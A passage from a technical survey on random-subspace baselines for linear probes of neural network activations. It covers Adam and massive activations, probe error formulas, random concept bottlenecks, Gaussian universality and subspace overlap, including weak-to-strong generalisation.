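The spread can be very different. The span of k randomly chosen units has both symmetries, yet it captures either all or none of w when w is a single unit, as in Kozak and colleagues' comparison. If w has equal entries for all units, the captured fraction is always k/d. Calculations that use only the average still hold under the weaker symmetry, but those that use the whole distribution may not. For example, with d = 4096 and k = 64, the average of 1 divided by the captured fraction is 66 for a uniformly random subspace, but infinite for randomly chosen units when w is a single unit.

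Symmetry only under permutations allows the all-ones direction, in which every unit has the same value, to be special. If the subspace captures an average share c of this direction, it captures an average share (k − c)/(d − 1) of any perpendicular direction. In the example, a subspace that always contains the all-ones direction has c = 1, which is 64 times the usual share. The average share for perpendicular directions falls only from 0.0156 to 0.0154.

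This exception matters for layers that apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so the average activation vector has a positive component along the all-ones direction. If the inputs to the ReLU are independent standard normals, the squared cosine between an activation vector and the all-ones direction is about 0.32, compared with an average of 0.0002 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Subtracting each unit's mean removes this effect when the units are independent.

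*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which linear changes before a nonlinear function can be matched by a linear change after it. For ReLU, the only such changes are permuting units and multiplying them by positive numbers. A sign flip fails because ReLU sends 2 to 2 and −2 to zero, and no linear map can turn zero back into 2. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the allowed changes for GELU and sigmoid also only permute and rescale units.

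To test this, Godfrey and colleagues changed the weights feeding into one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Random permutations with positive scaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotations. They also rotated the representations of larger image networks and counted how many of the resulting directions matched a human concept. The count fell as they rotated further from the original units in a ResNet-50 with a ReLU at the layer's output. It did not fall in a version without that ReLU, and it rose in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks a nonlinearity at that point.

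The networks without the final nonlinearity had far fewer units that matched concepts to begin with, so they had fewer to lose. Still, the comparison suggests that random orientation relative to the units is a poor assumption just after a ReLU and a better one where layers pass on their outputs linearly. This fits Hernandez and Andreas's finding that linguistic subspaces in BERT's layer outputs, where no ReLU is applied, did not align with individual units.

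### Preferred coordinates in transformers

A transformer's residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the network's function almost unchanged. If training preserved this symmetry, a feature would spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each, where d is the stream's dimension.

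Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found otherwise in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, far out in the tails of the distribution. They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. The entries of a randomly oriented vector have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but a random rotation brought it to almost exactly 3.

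One possible cause was layer normalisation, which subtracts the average across coordinates and rescales the result, and so treats coordinates differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that commutes with rotations did not remove the large values. Numerical precision was another possible cause, but rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3. The large values appeared in the coordinates the layers used for their computations when all layers shared one rotation, but only small traces remained when each layer had its own. These results made Adam the main suspected cause, although Elhage and colleagues did not consider this proved.

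Adam's path depends on the coordinate system because Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0.1) gives a step along the line through (1, 1), which is 39 degrees from the gradient's line. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient lies along the first axis, Adam's step lies along that axis too. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* identifies one exception. When the gradients are much smaller than a constant that Adam adds to the denominator, Adam scales every coordinate by nearly the same amount.

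Singh tested this dependence on pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose attention-head weights differed by a rotation. Under ordinary gradient descent, the pairs stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of the weights that determine attention differed by 56 percent. In a separate task, recovering a hidden matrix from partial measurements, Adam's error was 0.570, versus 0.201 for a variant that used one scale for all coordinates. A variant that restored the symmetry but kept some differences in scale reached 0.461, so Singh attributes only about 30 percent of the gap to the broken symmetry.

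These experiments show that Adam's coordinate system affects what a network learns, but not that it concentrates features in single coordinates. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) studies more directly how a feature spreads over coordinates. It trains networks to recognise digits from inputs that also contain a misleading shortcut. When random rotations spread the shortcut over many coordinates, AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay) fell about 19 percentage points behind training with an L2 penalty. When the rotations applied to the digits and the shortcut together, AdamW was 6 to 8 points ahead of gradient descent with that penalty.

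The largest-scale evidence that Adam contributes to outliers comes from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid preferred coordinates, and did not see the usual outliers. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, a modified optimiser called OrthoAdam, based on the view that coordinate-wise scaling partly causes high kurtosis.

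Architecture also affects how large activations become. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) changed how layers combine their outputs with the residual stream. The standard transformer it tested developed very large activations after the seventh layer, while two versions with altered connections developed no significant ones. Architecture may explain why a network develops such large values, while the optimiser may explain why they line up with coordinates.

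Researchers call the most extreme values massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they are typically fewer than ten entries in a hidden representation, orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that they occupy fixed coordinates that depend little on the input, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* places them at a single token position. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large values more generally.

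Their origin is still disputed. One explanation is that early feedforward layers amplify inputs along a particular direction, but *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) argues that this and other existing explanations are incomplete.

A single massive activation can dominate a vector's length. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an entry 100 times the typical size accounts for 71 percent of the squared length, and one 1,000 times the typical size accounts for 99.6 percent. A subspace fitted to the largest raw activations will almost certainly contain that coordinate axis, while a uniformly random subspace of low dimension captures little of it. But these activations change little between inputs, so their size is not evidence that they carry the property a probe predicts.

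Preferred coordinates rule out a subspace that is random relative to the units, but this may not affect a probe's results. Randomly rotating the stored activations before fitting a ridge probe hides the preferred coordinates without changing the probe's predictions or the angle between the relevant subspace and the target. The choice of coordinates does affect methods that select individual units, use a lasso penalty, or divide each unit by its standard deviation.

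### The choice of inner product

A uniform distribution over subspaces requires defining length and angle. The model uses the ordinary inner product of the activation coordinates, but the function a network computes may not determine which inner product to use. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) considers a hidden representation h followed by a linear layer W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, doesn't change the output. It does change angles, unless D is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with an overall rescaling.

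The captured fraction can therefore change even when a probe's best predictions do not. In the film review example with uncorrelated activations of variance 1, the plane of the first and third units captured 0.36 of the squared length of w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and left a squared error of 0.64. If we multiply the first activation by 3 and divide its target weight by 3, the target becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0) and every score stays the same. The plane now captures only 0.06 of the squared length, but the best probe on that plane still has a squared error of 0.64.

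Cain applied such changes to two trained image classifiers. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of activation vectors changed by an average of 0.13 in a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.05 in one trained on photographs. When the transformation stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37 percent of the photographs had a different nearest neighbour.

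Whitening is one way to fix the inner product. It rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance. Before whitening, the variances in the digits network ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. In whitened coordinates, the captured fraction is the share of the target's variance that the best linear probe can explain. A uniformly random subspace in these coordinates therefore explains k/d of the variance on average, for every fixed target.

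A subspace that is uniformly random in whitened coordinates is generally not uniformly random in the original ones, because the two coordinate systems have different inner products. In the earlier layer with variances 10, 1 and 1, a random plane leaves 16 percent of the average target's variance unexplained if it is drawn in the original coordinates, and 33 percent if it is drawn in whitened coordinates.

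Gradient descent with Gaussian initialisation commutes with rotations but not with arbitrary invertible maps, so the training argument applies to the ordinary inner product. Li and colleagues list Newton's method, starting from zero weights, as an example of a method that commutes with every invertible map. Cain's result concerns the function a finished network computes, so it does not make every inner product equally suitable as a model of training. His experiments changed one hidden layer of fairly small networks, just before a linear classifier.

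The choice between measures also depends on the probe. With enough data for a unique solution, an unregularised least-squares probe makes the same predictions after any invertible change of coordinates, so the share of variance explained is more informative than the captured fraction in the original coordinates. A ridge probe's predictions can change, because it penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

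## The error of a probe trained on a random subspace

A probe trained on a random subspace makes errors because it misses the part of the target that lies outside the subspace and because the rest has to be estimated from a limited number of examples. For a least-squares probe and isotropic Gaussian activations, one formula accounts for both sources of error.

Suppose each activation vector x consists of d independent standard normal numbers, and each label equals wᵀx plus independent Gaussian noise with variance v. The probe uses only the k coordinates of x inside the subspace and trains on n labelled examples. Its test error is the average squared difference, on new inputs, between its prediction and the noiseless value wᵀx. A probe that always predicts zero therefore has a test error of |w|².

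### Deriving the formula

Let P be the projector onto the subspace. The target direction w splits into a part inside the subspace, Pw, and a part outside it, w − Pw. The outside part adds (w − Pw)ᵀx to each label, a Gaussian term with variance L = |w − Pw|². When the activations are isotropic Gaussian, this lost signal is independent of the probe's inputs, so the probe can't predict it or distinguish it from label noise. The probe therefore behaves like one trained in k dimensions on a target that lies entirely within them, with noise variance v + L.

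This noise shifts the fitted weights away from their correct values. If Z is the n × k matrix of visible coordinates, the average squared length of the shift is (v + L) times the average trace of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹. Each of the k diagonal entries of this inverse is 1 divided by a sum of n − k + 1 squared standard normals, which averages 1/(n − k − 1). Because the activations are isotropic, a shift in the weights adds its squared length to the test error, so the average test error is L + (v + L)k/(n − k − 1).

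By the k/d law, L averages (1 − k/d)|w|² over random subspaces. The total is linear in L, so for k ≤ n − 2 the average test error is

(1 − k/d)|w|² + (v + (1 − k/d)|w|²) · k/(n − k − 1).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove this for k randomly chosen units. They credit the case k ≤ n to Breiman and Freedman (1983) and extend it to k > n. Their formula has an extra v because they compare predictions with noisy labels. Random units and a uniformly random subspace have the same average error because the formula depends only on the average captured fraction. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives similar formulas for activations from random parts of a Fourier matrix.

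### Worse than predicting zero

When d = 1000, k = 50, n = 200, |w| = 1 and v = 0.25, the lost signal is 0.95. This raises the effective noise variance to 0.25 + 0.95 = 1.20, and multiplying by 50/149 gives an estimation error of 0.40. The total error is about 1.35, which is worse than the error of 1.0 from always predicting zero. If the subspace contains w, the lost signal is zero and the total error is 0.25 × 50/149, or about 0.08.

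The table shows the same calculation for other values of k. For k > n, the calculation uses the shortest weight vector that fits the training data.

| Dimensions k | Error, random subspace | Error, subspace containing w |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

When k is close to n, the examples barely determine the weights, so small amounts of noise cause large errors, and the average error is infinite for k between n − 1 and n + 1. The error falls again for larger k, a pattern known as double descent. When the probe uses all 1,000 dimensions, the 200 training inputs span a uniformly random subspace, and the shortest solution recovers the part of w inside it. That part accounts for a fifth of the squared length of w on average, which leaves an error of 0.80, and label noise adds 0.06.

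For a least-squares probe with k ≤ n − 2, each added random dimension lowers the average error if n > 1 + d(1 + v/|w|²) and raises it if n is smaller. This threshold comes from requiring the average error to be below |w|², and it doesn't depend on k because k cancels out of the inequality. In the example, the threshold is 1,251 examples. Even above it, the gain is small when k is small. With 2,000 examples, the 50-dimensional probe has an error of 0.98, and more data cannot bring it below 0.95.

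The error varies little from one random subspace to another. The captured fraction has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the error, averaged over training sets, is between about 1.33 and 1.38 for most subspaces. With 200 training examples, a 50-dimensional subspace would have to capture 31 percent of the squared length of w to match the error of predicting zero, about 27 standard deviations above the mean.

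Belkin and colleagues contrast random selection with "prescient" selection, which takes the units with the largest weights in w first. One of their settings has 100 units, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.04, and the squared weight of the jth unit is proportional to 1/j². By their formula, prescient selection does best with 14 units, where its error is about 0.08. Random selection has an error of 1.36 with 14 units and does best with all 100, where its error is 0.63.

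In this setting, the random-subspace model is a baseline for features unrelated to the target. If a probe on 50 learned dimensions has an error of 0.3 where the formula gives 1.35, the learned subspace is somehow related to w. The formula can't predict the error of a probe on features that training has selected for the target, and subspaces aligned with high-variance directions need different formulas.

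### Random concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image on concepts a person can name, such as "blue head", and then computes the class from those scores. In the common version, a frozen backbone network produces a representation z, which a matrix with k rows maps to k concept scores. A linear layer then computes the class from the scores, so it is a linear probe that uses only k directions of z.

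Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, asked what happens if the concepts mean nothing. They filled the concept matrix with independent standard normal numbers and considered any linear function wᵀz + b that a classifier might compute from the full representation. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the best linear function of the k random scores approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

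λ_max (1 − k/d)|w|² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction.

The proof starts by choosing the constant term so that the two functions have the same mean. The remaining error is the variance of their difference over z. This variance is at most λ_max times the squared distance between w and the weight vector that the random scores produce. The closest available weight vector is the projection of w onto the span of the concept matrix's rows. That span is a uniformly random subspace, so the squared distance averages (1 − k/d)|w|². Once k reaches d, the rows span the whole space with probability one, so the final layer can reproduce any linear function of z exactly.

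With enough concepts, high accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are meaningful. If someone replaced all the concept scores with arbitrary mixtures of the backbone's activations, kept the labels "blue head" and "short pointed beak", and retrained the final layer, the model could still match the accuracy of a linear layer trained directly on the backbone. That accuracy would reflect what the backbone represents.

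This is compatible with the random probe doing worse than predicting zero. The theorem concerns the best possible final layer, so it covers the lost signal but not the error from estimating weights with limited data. That probe also used only a twentieth of the dimensions, whereas a concept layer often has about as many scores as the representation has dimensions. Classification also tolerates more error, because an error in a class score matters only if it changes which class scores highest.

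The bound can be very loose when the variances are unequal, because it treats every lost direction as if it had the highest variance. In the earlier layer with three uncorrelated units of variance 10, 1 and 1, and two random concepts, the bound is 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 for every unit-length w. If w selects only the second unit, the average error is 0.45, and even a constant prediction has an error of only 1. If w selects only the first unit, the average error is 1.02, about a tenth of the target's variance, compared with a third in an isotropic layer. The error is proportionally smaller because the high-variance unit dominates both random mixtures and can be recovered well from them. In Cain's digits network, the bound for k = d/2 would be more than a thousand times the total variance of the weakest direction.

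Random concepts can therefore work better than the bound suggests when the classes depend on high-variance directions.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues developed their theorem to explain why randomly chosen concepts could approach the accuracy of carefully selected ones in earlier work. In their own test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random concept layer came close to the best accuracy when the final layer could use many concepts per class, but its accuracy dropped quickly as they reduced that number.

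Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts, defined as the number of nonzero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. A model for 200 bird species with 1,000 nonzero weights has five effective concepts, which they regard as few enough for a person to inspect. The table gives accuracies in percent at five effective concepts. LF-CBM, an earlier method, gets concept scores from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. VLG-CBM, their own method, uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible in each training image.

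| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 30 | 57 | 66 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18 | 53 | 60 |
| CUB (birds) | CLIP | 25 | 31 | 60 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41 | 60 | 73 |
| CUB (birds) | ResNet-18 | 69 | 54 | 76 |

In most rows, the limit clearly separates random concepts from trained ones. In the last row, however, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 percentage points and retain nine tenths of the 76.7 percent accuracy that the backbone reaches without a bottleneck. This backbone had already learned to classify the same birds, so its representation may separate the species along strong directions that appear in almost any random mixture.

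Selection also helps the random layer. The 512 random concepts are drawn independently of the target, but the final layer is trained to select among them for each class using the labels, so the selected concepts depend on the target. If the representation is isotropic and has 512 dimensions, five concepts picked without using the labels capture about 1 percent of the squared length of w, while the five that align best with w capture about 8 percent.

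Selection also makes one of the paper's comparisons uneven. LM4CV, another earlier method, scored below the random layer on all four datasets with the CLIP backbone, reaching only 4 percent on ImageNet. Its final layer connects every class to every concept, so at this level it has five concepts in total, while the random layer had 4,096 available for selection.

The limit clearly helps with explanations. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in several bird classifiers. This changed 49 to 98 percent of the decisions of three models trained without the limit, but only 0.12 percent of the decisions of VLG-CBM, which was trained with it. For the three models without the limit, a list of the top five concepts would have left out much of what determined the decision.

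### Information leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines a concept bottleneck as leaking when its concept layer passes on information about the target that the concept labels do not contain. A random layer is an extreme case, because it has no concept labels and can still pass on everything a linear classifier needs. Even accurate trained concepts can leak. For example, a score for "blue head" might be high for every blue-headed bird but also vary slightly with the species, and a final layer can learn to use that variation.

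*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a concept's score carries more information about the class than the concept's true value does, from leakage between concepts, where the score carries extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both in four architectures. The basic concept bottleneck model had a task leakage of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, had almost none, but it predicts the class directly from the image, so its low task leakage does not mean that its decisions depend on the concepts.

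Other tests alter the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels across images. The shuffled labels carry no information about their images, so any accuracy above chance must come from other information. It also replaces a trained model's concept scores with the true values. This raised the accuracy of three kinds of model but sharply lowered that of LF-CBM, whose final layer had evidently relied on information in the scores other than the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on predicted concepts and another on true concepts, starting with the concepts least correlated with the class. It measures leakage by how much better the classifier trained on predicted concepts performs.

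The number of effective concepts does not directly measure any of this. It limits how many scores the final layer can combine, but a single real-valued score can carry information about many things. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a remedy: passing on only a yes-or-no prediction for each concept.

A random linear layer can at best preserve what a linear probe could already read, but a random nonlinear layer can make new properties linearly readable. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, consider two classes of inputs that fill two r-dimensional subspaces with no direction in common. No linear classifier can separate the classes, because each subspace contains −x whenever it contains x. But the squared length of an input's projection onto the first subspace, minus that of its projection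 onto the second, is positive for one class and negative for the other. A linear classifier can compute such differences from the output of a layer that takes linear combinations of the input's coordinates, with random Gaussian weights, and squares them. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the classes become linearly separable once the layer's width is of order r³ log r / sin²θ, where θ is the smallest principal angle between the subspaces. This width does not depend on the dimension of the input space. So a probe can become more accurate from one layer to the next even if training has taught the network nothing about the property being probed.

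### When the Gaussian assumption is harmless

Real activations are not Gaussian, but only part of the error formula depends on that assumption. The lost-signal term requires only equal variances, while the estimation-error term also requires that the lost signal be independent of the visible coordinates and that the average of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ equal its Gaussian value.

Many results suggest that this second part is often harmless too. Gaussian universality, or Gaussian equivalence, is the claim that replacing the activations with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance leaves a linear model's training and test errors unchanged when the number of examples and the dimension are both large. The usual justification is the central limit theorem. A probe's score is a weighted sum of many activations, and if these are only weakly dependent and no small group of them dominates, the sum is nearly Gaussian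 whatever their individual distributions. For this to hold, the fitted weights must not align with a direction in which the data are non-Gaussian, as Mai and Liao (2024) explain in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*.

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews where mathematicians have proved universality. The earliest proofs required independent activations. Later ones cover some models of very wide networks, and the random features of an untrained layer when the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions grow in proportion. Simulations have also matched Gaussian predictions for trained networks and real datasets. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) notes that every proof it reviews allows at most weak correlation between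 features or between training examples.

With squared loss, the Gaussian model can predict test error correctly even when the score is not Gaussian. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) find that the limiting test error of ridge regression on a linear target with independent noise depends on the activations only through their mean and covariance. Their general theory relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, although earlier work had proved many cases for squared loss. In one simulation, the activations were independent and each had a distribution with two peaks. The Gaussian prediction was correct for squared loss, even though the scores were visibly non-Gaussian, but it failed once they mixed in some absolute-value loss.

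The least-squares formula should therefore be a good approximation for many non-Gaussian layers, provided the variances are equal and the dependence between activations is weak.

### Random labels

Universality is especially strong when the labels are independent of the inputs. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, by Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), studies the training loss of linear classifiers when each input is labelled 1 or −1 by a coin flip. They prove that inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters with the same covariance give the same limiting loss as a single Gaussian with the matching covariance. As the regularisation goes to zero, the loss also stops depending on the covariance. For three image datasets, each transformed by a fixed feature map, the measured losses were indistinguishable from the Gaussian curve.

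A least-squares probe's possible predictions on its n training examples form a k-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and fitting the probe projects the vector of labels onto this subspace. Since the labels are independent coin flips, the projection has k/n of the vector's squared length on average, for any fixed inputs of full rank. This is the k/d law with a random target and an arbitrary subspace. A probe with 50 dimensions and 200 examples therefore explains on average a quarter of the variance of random labels on its training set, but learns nothing that helps on new inputs.

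Random labels are a useful control for probes, and Hernandez and Andreas used arbitrarily assigned labels for a similar purpose. The Gaussian theory is reliable for random labels because the experimenter assigns them independently of the data.

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* extends the analysis to labels that depend on the inputs through a target direction w, with inputs again drawn from Gaussian clusters. It finds the same errors as for a single Gaussian under common losses when all clusters have the same covariance and w is uniformly random, which makes w nearly perpendicular to the cluster means. Even a small correlation between w and the cluster means makes the errors differ, and strongly unequal covariances can too.

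The properties that people want to probe often separate clusters, and then w does correlate with the cluster means.

### Where universality fails

Mai and Liao analyse classification when the data consist of independent factors, only a few of which depend on the class. They prove that accuracy matches the Gaussian prediction if and only if the noise in those few factors is Gaussian. The other factors can have any distribution with bounded fourth moments.

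An example with a single factor shows why. Suppose the factor equals √2 times the label, which is 1 or −1, plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier that predicts the sign of this factor is wrong 7.9 percent of the time if the noise is Gaussian and 9.2 percent of the time if it is uniform. If the noise is always 1 or −1, the classifier is never wrong. The means and variances are the same in all three cases.

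Mai and Liao's simulations used factors with uniformly random directions in the ambient space. Universality still failed, because a trained classifier finds the informative factor whatever its direction.

Squared loss produces a classifier equivalent to one trained on matching Gaussian data, so it can't adapt to the shape of the informative factor's distribution, although the classifier's accuracy still depends on that shape. In a test where the noise in this factor was either 1 or −1, logistic regression did better than squared loss with the best possible regularisation, but it had no advantage on Gaussian data with the same covariance.

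Wen and colleagues found that the standard Gaussian model can fail for random features when the numbers of features and examples both grow like the square of the input dimension. With that many features, a linear model can learn quadratic functions of the input. If the target depends on a single input direction u, the fitted score contains a multiple of (uᵀx)² − 1, which is skewed however large the dimension is. If the target is instead a sum of many products of coordinates with random coefficients, the score is nearly Gaussian. The Gaussian model makes the same prediction for both targets. This prediction was correct for the sum of products, but it failed for the single-direction target whenever the training or test loss was not quadratic.

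A Gaussian approximation can greatly underestimate a linear classifier's error, even when its mean and variance are correct. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) gives an example. The root of a binary tree holds a hidden label of 1 or −1. Each node passes its value to two children, and each copy flips with probability ε. A linear classifier must recover the label from the last generation alone. Taking the sign of the sum of those values works well when ε is small. But if exactly one of the first two copies flips, the two halves of the tree carry opposite signals and the sign of the sum is no better than a coin toss. This alone makes the error at least about ε. For a deep tree with ε = 0.02, the Gaussian approximation gives an error of about 0.05 percent, whereas the true error is at least about 2 percent.

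Universality also fails on familiar data. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier on raw pixels to separate the handwritten digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave a substantially different accuracy.

Two further exceptions do not depend on the label. The first occurs when the coordinates of each activation vector share a random scale, so that some inputs produce much longer vectors than others. Averaging over coordinates does not remove this scale, and Mai and Liao cite results in which the error depends on how it varies. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) shows that universality also fails for activations with infinite variance, where the limiting error depends on how heavy the tails are.

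When the Gaussian assumption fails along the label direction, the corrections are similar. Wen and colleagues keep the true distribution of the features along the target's few directions and treat all other directions as Gaussian. Garnier-Brun and colleagues do the same for the sum over the tree. Both corrected theories match simulations. Yaakoubi and colleagues' general formula has the same structure. It approximates the score as the projection of the activations onto the average fitted weights, plus independent Gaussian noise.

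The Gaussian assumption seems safer for a random subspace than for a learned one. Suppose the activation along w is always 1 or −1 and all perpendicular directions are Gaussian. A learned subspace that contains w then includes a direction with a kurtosis of 1, far from the Gaussian value of 3. In a random 50-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional layer, the direction closest to w has a cosine of about 0.22 with it, and activations along that direction have a kurtosis of 2.995. A Gaussian formula would therefore describe the random baseline almost perfectly but give the wrong accuracy for the learned subspace.

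## The overlap of two representations

Some questions about probes depend on the angles between two subspaces. These might contain a pretrained network's features and its new training data, or the features of two different networks. Some theorems require only that the subspaces avoid a few exceptional positions, while others depend on the value of the overlap. For a k-dimensional and an m-dimensional subspace of R^d, the overlap averages km/d if one is uniformly random and independent of the other.

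### Avoiding exceptional positions

Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning, which also retrains the pretrained network. In their linear model, a feature extractor B turns an input x into k features Bx, and a linear head v gives the prediction vᵀBx. Here d is the dimension of the input rather than of a layer. The training inputs span an m-dimensional subspace S, and the rows of the ideal feature extractor span a k-dimensional subspace R.

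Fine-tuning changes B only along S, because gradient descent leaves Bu unchanged for any direction u perpendicular to every training input. The head adapts to the changed features along S and then no longer suits the unchanged features outside S. Probing keeps all features fixed, so if they are good, a head that is right on S is also right elsewhere.

Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, probing's error on inputs from a different distribution becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. The proof requires every principal angle between R and S to lie strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. If an angle were 90 degrees, some combination of the features would be zero on all training inputs, so the probe could not learn that combination's weight. If there were only one feature and its angle were 0 degrees, fine-tuning would only rescale that feature,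 and the two methods would agree.

A uniformly random S satisfies the condition with probability one if k is smaller than both m and d − m. To prove this, Kumar and colleagues hold S fixed as the span of the first m coordinates and let R be the span of a d × k Gaussian matrix. The smallest cosine between R and S is then at least the smallest singular value of the matrix's first m rows divided by the largest singular value of the whole matrix. The first m rows form a Gaussian matrix with more rows than columns, so its smallest singular value is positive with probability one.

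Kumar and colleagues mention d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100 as an illustration. For these sizes, Aubrun's formula puts all 100 angles between about 39 and 51 degrees. The lemma guarantees, with 99 percent confidence, only that the smallest cosine is at least 0.15, well below the limiting value of 0.63.

The condition does not require S to be uniformly random. An angle is exactly 0 or 90 degrees only if a certain determinant vanishes, which has probability zero under any distribution with a smooth density. If pretraining tilts R until all its angles to S are 5 degrees, the overlap is 99 instead of the 50 that km/d predicts, but the theorem still applies. Exact structure in the data can break the condition. For example, a feature that depends only on pixels that are blank in every training image is exactly perpendicular to S.

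The angles do affect how good the pretrained features must be. For Gaussian training data, Kumar and colleagues show that probing does better if the error in the features is below a threshold proportional to the product of the sine of the smallest angle and the squared cosine of the largest. The threshold is about a third of its value for a random S if all angles are 5 degrees, and about a thirty-fourth if they are all 85 degrees.

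The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of ten test sets that differed from the training data, and the two exceptions were built to resemble that data closely. On photographs of animals, fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for unfamiliar kinds. This difference has the predicted sign but is small, perhaps because unfamiliar images also vary along many of the training directions. Training the head first and then fine-tuning moved the features about a twentieth as far and had the best average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

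### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers study it as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model and outperformed it by nearly 20 percent.

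*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this gain by the overlap of two subspaces. The weak and strong models have frozen features in a common d-dimensional space. The weak model's features span a subspace of dimension d_w, and the strong model's span one of dimension d_s. The weak model fits a least-squares probe to n examples whose labels contain noise of variance v. It then labels N new inputs, and the strong model fits a probe to those labels.

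Their correlation dimension, written c here, is another name for the overlap of the two subspaces. (Their introduction describes it as a sum of cosines, but the definition and the theorem use squared cosines.) If the features are jointly Gaussian and n exceeds d_w + 1, the noise in the original labels gives the strong model's predictions a variance of

v/(n − d_w − 1) × [c + (d_s/N)(d_w − c)].

For the weak model itself, the bracket is replaced by d_w. The factor in front is the estimation error per dimension, as in the formula for a probe on a random subspace. The strong model reproduces the part of the weak model's error that lies in its own subspace, however many inputs the weak model labels. It cannot predict the rest from its features, so the rest acts like fresh label noise, and fitting d_s weights to N examples retains only d_s/N of it. (There is no correction to N because Dong and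 colleagues measure the error on the same N inputs.)

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of recognising the brand of a car. A strong model might use the logo, which takes few features, and a weak model the overall design, which takes many. Drawing on intuition about random subspaces, they argue that such subspaces are probably almost orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

### What chance overlap would imply

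If one of the subspaces is uniformly random, c averages d_s d_w/d. Dividing the strong model's variance by the weak model's then gives

1 − (1 − d_s/d)(1 − d_s/N).

The weak model's dimension cancels. With unlimited inputs to label, the strong model would keep only a share d_s/d of the weak model's variance.

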